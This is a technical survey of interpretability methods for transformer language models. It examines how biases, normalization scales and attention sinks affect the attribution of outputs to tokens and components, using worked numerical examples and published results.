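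Hesse and colleagues tested this on three convolutional image classifiers. Removing the biases before training lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses) from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16 and from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50. The average relative difference between the two attribution methods fell from 79–98% to at most 1.2%. These 2021 figures are also dated, but they show that biases were not essential to those networks.

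Even in a transformer without biases, the token credits from gradient times input do not add up to the logit. Llama models have no biases, but doubling the embeddings does not double the logit, because normalization cancels the doubling before the residual stream enters each block. The credits do add up to the logit when the attention weights, gates and normalization scales are frozen, as in LibraGrad.

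### Where open language models keep their biases

GPT-2 and the Pythia models have biases in their attention projections, feed-forward blocks and layer normalization. Most later open models have few or none. Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral 7B have no biases in any of these places. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (2024) has them only in the projections that produce queries, keys and values, and Qwen3 (2025) has none. But OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) has biases in its attention projections and feed-forward blocks.

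Qwen2.5 has biases in its attention queries, keys and values, and each has a different effect. Because attention weights sum to one, a bias in the values adds the same vector to a head's output whatever the weights are. A bias $b_q$ in the queries adds $b_q\cdot k_j$ to the score for token $j$, so the head favors certain tokens regardless of which token is attending. In a model without rotary encoding, a bias $b_k$ in the keys would add the same amount to every score, and the softmax would cancel it. Qwen2.5 uses a rotary encoding, which rotates $b_k$ along with the rest of the key. The amount $b_k$ adds therefore depends on the distance between the tokens, which makes the key bias partly a position signal.

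Methods that freeze the attention weights attribute nothing to the query and key biases. That leaves only the value bias to account for, which is the simplest of the three.

### The bias part of a hidden state

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, measured how much of BERT's output consists of biases. They wrote the final vector for each token as a sum of four parts:

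$$e_t=i_t+h_t+f_t+c_t .$$

Here $i_t$ comes from the input embeddings, $h_t$ from attention, $f_t$ from the feed-forward blocks and $c_t$ from biases. Later normalization layers rescale each part, using the scales from the forward pass. The bias part also includes the means that layer normalization subtracts, so it is not made up only of parameters.

Mickus and colleagues measured each part's share by taking its dot product with the full vector and dividing by the full vector's squared length, so the four shares add up to one. In the base version of BERT, the bias part made up as much as 23% of the output, while the input part made up 4.5%. In layer 11 of 12, the bias part was the largest of the four.

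They then had BERT predict hidden words from only some of the parts. The first column of results uses BERT's own output layer. For the second, they trained a new output layer for each combination of parts.

| Parts used | Accuracy, BERT's output layer | Accuracy, new output layer |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 57.33% | 55.69% |
| All but the bias part | 32.45% | 55.49% |
| Feed-forward part alone | 1.36% | 53.77% |
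| Feed-forward and bias parts | 48.78% | 53.69% |
| Bias part alone | 4.44% | 9.72% |

Removing the bias part lowers the accuracy of BERT's own output layer by almost 25 points, but lowers that of a new output layer by only 0.2. The bias part therefore contains little information about the hidden word that the other parts lack. BERT's own layer loses accuracy without it because that layer was trained on vectors that include it. A large drop in accuracy after removing a constant can be the kind of damage that Li and Janson call spoofing, and is not a sign that the constant carried information.

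### Word frequency in the last bias

The bias vector $b_{LN}$ in GPT-2's final layer normalization has a clear function, because the only step between it and the softmax is multiplication by the unembedding matrix. It adds $b_{LN}\cdot U_w$ to the logit of each token $w$, the same amount for every text. This attribution is exact and doesn't require freezing any part of the model's computation.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that the bias raises the logits of common words and lowers those of rare ones. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the change in a token's logit and the token's frequency in the training text was 0.78.

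Kobayashi and colleagues then removed the bias and compared the model's average predictions over 5,000 texts with the word frequencies of the training corpus. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Model | With the bias | Without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
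| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The intact GPT-2 models all match the corpus equally well, so the larger ones must get word frequencies mostly from somewhere else. BERT has another bias, with one number for each token in the vocabulary, that it adds directly to the logits. Removing this bias raised the divergence of BERT base only to 0.23, even though the bias seems the natural place to store word frequencies.

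The bias also shifts when the training text changes. After Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the bias's correlation with word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Its correlation with word frequency in the original corpus fell only from 0.78 to 0.73.

If GPT-2 small gives "the" a high logit, part of the reason is that "the" is common, and that part should not be attributed to any token in the prompt. The LayerNorm bias $b_{LN}$ cancels when we compare a word's logit across two prompts, but not when we compare two words in the same prompt, because it adds a different amount to each word's logit. An explanation of why the model prefers one name $w$ to another name $w'$ should therefore include $b_{LN}\cdot(U_w-U_{w'})$.

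Llama and other models that use RMSNorm have no such vector. If they favor common words in every context, the preference must come from the residual stream, perhaps through a fixed first token that acts as a bias.

### Should an attribution drop constants?

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, leave out the attention and feed-forward biases because constants "carry no per-input information". Their method, UNPACK, freezes the attention weights and neuron activations of GPT-2 and Pythia at their values for one prompt. The model then becomes a linear graph of components, and UNPACK passes the logit's credit back through this graph to the tokens.

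This is literally true of the last bias in GPT-2. The results for BERT also support it, since a new output layer does almost as well without the bias part. UNPACK also ranks tokens well without any bias entries. In a test that zeroed GPT-2 small's token embeddings in order of credit on 300 sentences, it scored 0.085, compared with 0.066 for AttnLRP and about zero for a random ranking.

However, the input determines how much of a bias reaches the output. The ReLU unit's bias is 0.4 in every text, but it contributes 0.4 in text A, where the unit is on, and nothing in text C, where the unit is off. That contribution alone is enough to tell the two texts apart. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret argue that one can ignore the bias of a linear model but not the biases of a deep network, which do not collapse into a single constant.

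Bias contributions in an image network can carry a lot of information about the picture. According to the 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues, *Bias Also Matters* found that a network could classify more than 30% of the pictures in CIFAR-100 correctly from its bias contributions alone. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, so if the bias contributions were the same for every picture, the network would always give the same answer and be right 1% of the time.

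In BERT, the bias part alone identified only 9.72% of the hidden words, while always guessing "the" would identify 6%. One likely reason for the low score is that Mickus and colleagues assign the biases that act before the activation function in the feed-forward blocks to the feed-forward part. The text can change the remaining biases' contributions only through normalization, not by switching units on and off.

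Although a bias parameter carries no information about the text, its contribution to the output can carry information that comes entirely from the text, because the text sets the gates. A separate entry for the bias accurately describes what the output is made of, but it would be wrong to read that entry as an effect that would have been there without these tokens.

Dropping biases also causes a practical problem that doesn't depend on this argument. UNPACK divides a neuron's credit among earlier components in proportion to what each one added to the neuron's input, but it leaves out the bias, so the bias's share goes to the other components. This is proportional spreading, except that a lower limit on the denominator stops credits from growing too large. That limit has no effect in text B, so both tokens would get positive credit for a unit whose input they lowered. GPT-2 uses GELU instead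 of ReLU, but this step works the same way.

Including the bias as one more component of the linear graph fixes this problem. A user who doesn't care about constants can hide that entry afterwards, and the tokens' credits will still have the right signs.

Leaving out bias parameters doesn't remove everything constant from an attribution. Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on prompts that end with a choice between two names, one of which has already occurred twice. GPT-2 small completes these with the other name, using a known set of attention heads. On control prompts in which no name repeats, the known components in layers 2 to 6 received credit less often, by 30 to 70 percentage points, while components in layer 0 received it about as often as on the original prompts. Chen and colleagues compare the layer 0 components to a bias term because they get high credit whether or not the model is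 doing the task. These components read the text, so no rule about parameters would exclude them. Chen and colleagues needed matched control prompts to find them.

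## Normalization statistics

A bias has the same value for every text. The number by which a normalization layer divides differs at every position of every text, because the model computes it from the vector it is about to normalize. For a vector $x$ with $H$ entries, layer normalization and RMSNorm return

$$\text{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\rho}\odot\gamma,$$

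$$\mu=\frac1H\sum_h x_h,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1H\sum_h(x_h-\mu)^2+\varepsilon},\qquad \rho=\sqrt{\frac1H\sum_h x_h^2+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the gain, $\beta$ is the bias, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) describes RMSNorm as widely used in modern language models.

### Folding the linear parts into the weights

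Most of this computation is linear. As Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out, one can merge the centering, the gain and the bias into neighboring layers without changing the model's output. If the next layer multiplies by $W$ and adds $b$, then

$$\text{LN}(x)\,W+b=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\,\big(\text{diag}(\gamma)W\big)+\big(\beta W+b\big).$$

The gain rescales the rows of $W$, and the bias becomes part of $b$. One can handle the centering by subtracting the mean from every embedding and from everything the blocks add to the residual stream. The stream then always has a mean of zero, so $\sigma$ equals $\rho$ and layer normalization reduces to RMSNorm without a gain.

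The division remains. Suppose the stream is the sum of components $c_1,\dots,c_n$, such as the token embedding and the output of each attention head and feed-forward block. Leaving out $\varepsilon$, the squared scale is

$$\rho^2=\frac1H\sum_i\sum_j c_i\cdot c_j .$$

Each component affects the scale through its own length and through its overlap with every other component at that position.

### Why gradient times input loses credit

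Because normalization cancels changes in a vector's length, gradient times input passes almost no credit through it. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much credit gets through. For layer normalization without gain and bias, gradient times input satisfies

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\text{Var}[x]}\sum_j R(y_j),$$

where $y$ is the normalized vector. The formula follows, like the FullGrad identity, from multiplying $x$ by a number $k$ and differentiating at $k=1$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, as in GPT-2, and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 of the credit survives. Residual connections carry some credit around the normalization layers inside the model, but nothing bypasses the final one.

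This loss is easy to overlook because it causes no software error. *HiLRP* (2026), a relevance method for vision transformers, gives normalization layers their own backward rule and warns that a layer without the rule forces each token's total credit to exactly zero. Some normalization layers in the image-model library timm do not receive the rule because they are variants with their own code. HiLRP's software therefore checks every layer and stops if one lacks the rule.

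Ali and colleagues restore the sum by treating $1/\sigma$ as a constant in the backward pass. Normalization is then a linear layer, and the usual relevance rule gives

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij}-\frac1H)}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j}-\frac1H)}\,R(y_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. For each $j$, the fractions add up to 1 over all $i$, so the layer passes on all the credit it receives. (Ali and colleagues define $H$ here as the number of tokens, but a language model averages over the entries of a single token's vector.) In practice, one tells the software not to send gradients through $\sigma$ and then computes gradient times input as usual. Arras and colleagues note that a similar rule works for RMSNorm. If the layer has a bias $\beta$, it still absorbs its share, and Ali and colleagues suspect that biases caused the small gaps that remained between their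 total credits and the model's output.

They also tested the frozen scale separately from frozen attention weights. Starting from an empty input, they added tokens or graph nodes in order of credit and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. Averaged over their nine datasets, the area under the probability curve was 0.728 for gradient times input, 0.737 with frozen attention, 0.777 with a frozen normalization scale and 0.783 with both. The frozen scale alone gave about nine tenths of the combined gain. This agrees with the large drop that Mehri and colleagues saw on images when they left out their change to normalization.

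### Shares of the output and effects of removal

Freezing the scale makes the components' credits sum to the output, but those credits don't predict what happens if a component is removed. Suppose the residual stream is the sum of component A, $(3,0)$, and component B, $(0,4)$. RMSNorm without a gain divides the sum $(3,4)$ by $\sqrt{12.5}=3.54$ and returns $(0.85,1.13)$. A readout of $(1,1)$ adds the two entries, so the output is 1.98.

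| Method | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Frozen scale | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.98 |
| Removal of one component | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| Shapley values | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients, $\varepsilon=0.00001$ | 1.76 | 0.22 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients, $\varepsilon=0.000001$ | 1.92 | 0.06 | 1.98 |

With the scale frozen at 3.54, A and B contribute 0.85 and 1.13 to the output. Removing A changes the stream to $(0,4)$ and lowers the scale to 2.83, so the normalized vector is $(0,1.41)$ and the output is 1.41. Removing B instead leaves $(3,0)$, which normalizes to $(1.41,0)$, and the output is again 1.41. Either removal lowers the output by 0.57, because dividing a lone component by its own scale gives the same value whatever the component's length.

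Gradient times input gives B negative credit because the readout is larger when the vector's two entries are closer to equal, and a longer B would make them more unequal. The gradient here is $(0.045,-0.034)$, at right angles to $(3,4)$, so the credits cancel. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes another consequence of this geometry. Researchers sometimes test whether a direction matters by deleting an activation's component along it. If the direction is a gradient at right angles to the activation, that component is zero and deleting it changes nothing.

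Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the right total. But along the path from zero to $(3,4)$, the output rises from 0 to nearly 1.98 within a tiny distance that depends on $\varepsilon$, and the gradients there are very large. The division of credit therefore depends on a constant included only for numerical safety. Both values of $\varepsilon$ in the table are common in language models.

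### The error in direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution uses the frozen scale, and researchers often read its results as though they were effects of removal. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the difference in GPT-2. They define the direct effect of a component $c$ as

$$\text{DE}(c)=\text{LN}(r)\,W_U-\text{LN}(r-c)\,W_U,$$

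where $r$ is the last state of the residual stream and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Their error measure is the average gap between the two methods, divided by the average size of the direct effect. In the example with A and B, the gaps are 0.28 and 0.57 and the direct effects are both 0.57, so the error is 75%.

In GPT-2 Small, an attention head's frozen-scale credit poorly predicts the effect of removing the head. The error was 49% (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%) on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. Baroni and colleagues then replaced every normalization scale in the model with a constant, fine-tuning the model as they went. The error in this version was 0%, which was certain in advance because the formulas for the credit and the removal effect are identical when the scale is constant. A control model that kept its normalization and had the same amount of fine-tuning had an error of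 58%.

They expected the change to help attribution patching as well. This method estimates the results of activation patching without rerunning the model for every component. It multiplies the change in an activation between two prompts by the gradient of the output:

$$\Delta\approx\nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{clean}}$ comes from a prompt that the model completes correctly, $a_{\text{corr}}$ comes from an altered prompt $x_{\text{corr}}$, and $f$ is usually a difference between two logits. Neel Nanda, who introduced the method, had identified layer normalization as an especially troublesome nonlinearity. Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small must name the person who receives an object, and they patched the residual stream before each block. Removing normalization changed the accuracy by −0.026 on average across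 layers, which means slightly larger errors, but this change is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.082 between layers.

### Is normalization the main source of error?

Normalization is the only source of error in direct logit attribution, because the method approximates nothing else. Attribution patching also approximates every softmax and activation function after the patched component, and the 49% total does not measure normalization's contribution separately.

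The result also seems to conflict with the large benefit that Ali and colleagues found from freezing the scale. One likely reason is that gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the whole activation, and normalization makes the gradient vanish in that direction. Attribution patching instead multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations. If two prompts differ only in the order of two names, most of that difference may point in other directions, where the gradient does not vanish.

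*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradients in attribution patching with relevance rules, one of which freezes the normalization scale. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956, but the gain can't be attributed to normalization because several rules were changed together. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) presents GIM, which freezes normalization and makes two other changes to the backward pass. Its ablation study found that all three changes contribute to GIM's performance.

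Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found GIM significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when they compared scores for individual components. They trace most of the error in attribution patching to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, and they correct it with a second derivative:

$$\Delta\approx\nabla_a M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H_M\,\delta .$$

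Here $M$ is the output score, $\delta$ is the change in the activation, and $H_M$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Splitting the patch into five steps reduced the error for the most important components from 18.1% to 3.0% on a name-swapping task in GPT-2, and from 19.8% to 3.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. On factual questions in Llama, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

Zhang and Wang count normalization among the nearly linear parts of the network, which fits the result from GPT-2 Small. But they did not test it separately, and their second derivative would correct for any curvature it adds. The experiment by Baroni and colleagues is still the most direct test, but it covers only one model, one task and one kind of activation. In that setting, it rules out normalization as the main source of error if fine-tuning did not make the other operations harder to approximate.

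### Confidence neurons

Some components affect the output almost entirely by changing the scale. Suppose the stream is $(3,4,0)$ and two candidate tokens have the readouts $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$. The scale is 2.89, so the logits are 2.42 and 1.04. If these are the only candidates, the model gives the first a probability of 80%.

Now a neuron adds component C, which is $(0,0,12)$. Neither readout uses the third entry, but the scale rises to 7.51. The logits shrink to 0.93 and 0.40, and the top token's probability falls from 80% to 63%. C has made the model less confident without changing its first choice. But with the scale frozen at 7.51, C's credit is zero for both tokens.

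Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons of this kind in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. They are also called entropy neurons, after the usual measure of how spread out a prediction is. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the neurons' outputs lie mostly along about a dozen directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero.

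To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through the scale, Stolfo and colleagues set its activation to its average and recorded the change in loss. They then repeated this with the scale held at its original value. If TE is the total effect and DE is the effect with the scale held fixed, the share that passes through the scale is

$$1-\frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}} .$$

In GPT-2 Small, the direct and total effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six confidence neurons they differed substantially, and the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total.

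Without normalization, such a neuron can barely affect the output. When Baroni and colleagues set the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium to their averages, the original model's loss increased, but the loss of the version without normalization did not change. The effect was also weaker in the control model, so fine-tuning alone accounts for some of the reduction.

The model without normalization was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original figure as 0.0019, which is outside the reported confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think that the inactive neurons explain only part of the overconfidence.

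Newer models have similar neurons, but they can be harder to spot. Stolfo and colleagues searched GPT-2 for neurons with unusually large output weights. According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), confidence neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons, so a search for large weights would miss them.

In GPT-2, a larger scale probably also shifts the predictions toward common words. The final bias raises the logits of those words, and the model adds it after dividing by the scale, so the bias keeps its full size while everything else shrinks.

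### Self-repair through rescaling

The scale can also hide the effect of removing a component. Researchers speak of self-repair when ablating a component lowers the logit by less than its direct effect, often because later components compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that the final normalization produces some self-repair even if no other component changes. For a head in the last layer, they derive

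$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the ablation, and the direct effects use the original scale. Removing A from the example makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.25. The rescaling of the existing logit adds $0.25\cdot1.98=0.49$, and the loss of A subtracts $1.25\cdot0.85=1.06$, which gives the total of −0.57. The frozen scale predicted −0.85, so the self-repair is 0.28, a third of A's direct effect.

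The repair occurs when the scale falls, which usually happens when a head that favors the correct token is removed. The head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the outputs of other components that favor the token, so removing it shortens the residual stream vector. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 90.7% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 98.8% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. Even a ratio of 1.02 between the old and new scales adds 0.2 to a logit difference of 10. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been supporting the token.

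Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of rescaling at around 30%, which they calculate as a share of the head's direct effect but elsewhere call a share of the self-repair, a different quantity. They used only the top 2% of tokens for each head and limited each token's value to between 0% and 100%, because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They note that a result of 30% could also mean that rescaling exceeded the direct effect in 30% of cases, and they treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate. The same mechanism operates in models with RMSNorm.

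Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit before comparing anything, because an amount that all logits share has no effect on the probabilities. Baroni and colleagues' formula for the direct effect does not subtract it. A change of scale also multiplies the shared amount, so some of the 49% error in GPT-2 Small may have no influence on the model's predictions.

### Choosing a remedy

Freezing the scale is the right choice for asking what an output consists of. It requires no extra computation, and the contributions sum to the output, apart from biases. It works only if the calculation includes every normalization in the path. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 also normalize each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a breakdown by attention head that left out this normalization summed to 3.05 times the amount it was meant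 to explain. Multiplying each head's output by the gain and dividing by the frozen scale brought the ratio to 0.9999.

Some methods omit the scale. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores heads as though the final normalization left vectors unchanged. Dividing every head's score by the same number would not change their ranking at a single step, but the scale differs between steps, so omitting it changes how much each step counts in an average.

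Attribution methods freeze the normalization scale at its value for the prompt being studied, so the model's output stays the same. Attribution graphs, which trace effects between features inside a model, do this too. Freezing every scale at an average over many prompts changes the model much more. When Heimersheim did this to all layers of GPT-2 Small at once, the model broke down completely, and fine-tuning could not repair it.

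Measuring the direct effect shows what would happen without a component. This takes little compute at the last step, where each component requires only one more normalization and unembedding. But the results don't add up to the logit. The 0.57 for A and the 0.57 for B together leave 0.85 of the output unexplained. Components that duplicate each other can also all appear unimportant.

One can also remove normalization from the model, as Baroni and colleagues did for all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced one normalization layer at a time and fine-tuned the model to recover before replacing the next. On a filtered set of texts, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. Heimersheim, who had earlier removed normalization from GPT-2 Small, estimated that a loss increase of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking that model from 117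 million to 93 million parameters.

On the unfiltered texts, GPT-2 XL without normalization had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model, because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. The median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. The first token's vector also lost most of its unusual length.

Baroni and colleagues show that GPT-2 can learn to do without normalization, and they conclude that normalization cannot play a substantial role in language modeling. Their results don't rule out that the original model uses it, and the confidence neurons are evidence that it does. Direct logit attribution is exact in the altered model, but that is the wrong network for studying why the original model was confident.

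The remaining option is to give the scale its own entry, as Stolfo and colleagues in effect do when they separate a neuron's total effect from its direct effect. This requires comparing two states of the model. When A is removed, the entries are −0.85 for A at the original scale and +0.28 for the change of scale, which add up to −0.57. When C is removed, the entry for C is zero and the entry for the change of scale is the whole change in the logit. Within a single output, there is no second scale to compare with, and an entry for the scale would count the components' influence twice.

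The size of the entry depends on the order of the two changes. Changing the scale first, as in Rushing and Nanda's formula, gives entries of −1.06 and +0.49 for A. A user who reports the scale separately should therefore state the order or average the results from both orders.

The squared scale can also be divided among the components that set it, with component $c_i$ contributing $c_i\cdot x/H$. C contributes 144/169 of the total, or 85%, although its frozen-scale credit is zero. Listing these shares next to the usual credits would make confidence neurons easier to notice and would take little extra computation. The shares describe only how the scale is made up, so estimating a component's effect through the scale still requires an ablation.

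## Attention sinks and the credit that flows to the first token

In many attention heads, most of the weight goes to the first token of the text, even if that token has nothing to do with the prediction. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and similar models. The paper uses the term attention sink only for tokens that receive this much attention but carry little content. In most decoders, the sink is the BOS token or the first word. In BERT, it can be the opening marker, a separator or a period, depending on the layer.

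### A head with nothing to fetch

Softmax weights sum to one, so a head must assign all of its attention weight even when no visible token matches the query. In an explanation that Su and colleagues call widely discussed, the weight then collects on one token. If that token's value vector is short, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Suppose a head reads from BOS and two words. The value of BOS is 0.2 and the values of the words are 5 and 3, measured by their effect on one logit. The table shows the head's output at three positions, split into a sink term from BOS and a content term from the words.

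| Position | Weight on BOS | Weights on the words | Sink term | Content term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.09, 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.04 | 3.80 | 3.84 |

At position A, BOS has 90% of the attention but contributes only 30% of the output. If an attention mask hides BOS there, the words' weights rise to 0.60 and 0.40, and the output rises from 0.6 to 4.2. Masking therefore gives BOS a credit of −3.6, while a method that freezes attention gives it 0.18. BOS mainly reduces the two words' weights to a tenth of what they would otherwise be, and freezing attention leaves out that effect.

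Removing a sink from a real model can make its predictions much worse. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how researchers named the phenomenon while trying to process long texts efficiently by keeping only recent tokens in memory. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of them permanently in memory brought it back down.

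Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, moved attention off the sink more selectively. In Qwen2.5-Omni and SALMONN2+, which take video, sound and text, they set the largest entry of the sink's key vectors to zero. Accuracy on two video question sets fell from 65.79% to 61.31% and from 54.14% to 48.62% in Qwen2.5-Omni. In SALMONN2+ it fell from 56.73% to 51.07% and from 51.71% to 37.76%. They conclude that the sink's keys carry meaningful information. A simpler explanation is that the attention had to go to other tokens, which then added content that the model normally keeps out.

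### How sinks form

Two detailed accounts from 2026 agree that an early feed-forward block gives the first token's vector a few enormous entries, which later heads turn into high attention scores. The accounts disagree about why the block responds to the first token in particular.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins its explanation with averaging. The first token attends only to itself, while later tokens receive an average of several value vectors, which varies less than a single vector. In Llama-2-7B, one neuron in layer 1 has unusually large weights and responds strongly only to the first token's unaveraged vector. It writes its output into a few entries of the residual stream. Attention to the first token and the length of that token's vector both jump at about layer 2.

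To test this, Li and colleagues stopped the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a sink. It also became a sink when they left the attention mask unchanged and enlarged the difference between the token's attention output and the average value vector. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor didn't make it a sink, so a longer vector alone isn't enough.

Kiya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their experiment that forced position 16 to attend only to itself and produced extremely large activations there. The share of heads that gave this position an average of more than 30% of their attention rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. They also found that position encoding matters little in these models. When they rotated the first token's key as if the token stood at a random later position, the share of heads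 with a sink at the first token fell only from 92% to 91% in Llama-3.2-3B.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that GPT-2 works differently. Its query bias favors the first position especially strongly. This happens because the first feed-forward block turns the first position vector into a vector with three very large entries, and the query bias and key weights amplify exactly those entries. The table gives the average attention to the first position from tokens in the second half of each text, across 300 texts of 40 tokens each.

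| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zero embedding for the first token | 0.561 |
| No query biases | 0.251 |
| No feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Second position vector in place of the first | 0.017 |

The last row is a problem for averaging as a general explanation, because the sink almost disappeared even though the first token still attended only to itself. So in GPT-2, the first token attending only to itself is not enough to produce a sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that each component of their mechanism is missing from some other model that has sinks, and conclude that training can build a sink from whatever components are available. Their conclusion fits the evidence better than a single cause does. It also means that a remedy that works in one model may fail in another.

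Attention sinks don't seem to require extremely long vectors either. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from GPT-2 Medium, the peak length of the first token's vector fell from about 3,600 to between 300 and 500. The share of heads in which the first token attracts at least 30% of the attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, so most of the sinks survived. They give no sink rate for the control model that kept its normalization, so fine-tuning may account for part of the drop. The count also misses any decline in a head's attention to the first token that stays above the 30% threshold, such as a fall from 90% to 35%.

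### Moving the BOS token

If attention sinks belonged to the BOS token, removing BOS from the prompt would eliminate them. Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS to position 8 and measured the average attention each position received from the head that attended to it most. Position 8 received 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B. They conclude that a sink follows the token rather than the position. But position 0, which now held an ordinary token, still received 0.59 in Llama.

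Kiya and colleagues did a similar experiment, swapping BOS with the token at position 16 (they count from one). The table gives the share of heads that had a sink at each place, again with a threshold of 30%.

| Model | BOS first: position 1 | BOS moved: position 1 | BOS moved: position 16 | No BOS: position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% | 92% |
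| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% | 3% |

In the two Llama models, both the BOS token and the first position attract attention. In Mistral the sink mostly follows BOS.

The two papers contradict each other on whether Llama 3.2 still forms an attention sink when its input doesn't start with BOS. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced BOS with a random uncommon token, attention to that token fell below 0.05, not far above the 0.024 that equal attention to all tokens would give. Kiya and colleagues found a sink in 92% of heads. The cause of the disagreement is unclear, because the models differ in size (1B and 3B) and Ruscio and colleagues' table does not name the layer. For attribution, it is safer to assume that some token will be a sink even without BOS. That token is then the first word of the user's text, and its credit is harder to interpret.

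### A fixed vector with a changing weight

With the sink at position 0, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$o_i=a_{i0}\,v_0+\sum_{j=1}^{i}a_{ij}\,v_j ,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$. Yoo and colleagues use this split and describe the sink term as a bias that the head adds to every token's output.

That is half right for a model that always starts with BOS. The causal mask fixes the activations at position 0, so $v_0$ is the same in every text, like a parameter. The weight $a_{i0}$, however, depends on the text. If $\bar a$ is the average weight over many texts and positions, the sink term has two parts:

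$$a_{i0}\,v_0=\bar a\,v_0+(a_{i0}-\bar a)\,v_0 .$$

Only $\bar a\,v_0$ is a true bias. In the example, the average weight is 0.80, so this constant part is 0.16. The remainder is 0.02 at positions A and B, where the head is nearly idle, and −0.12 at position C, where most of the attention goes to the words. The sink term therefore acts as a shared bias while the head is idle and nearly vanishes when the head attends to the words, so the text gates it much as it gates the bias of a ReLU unit.

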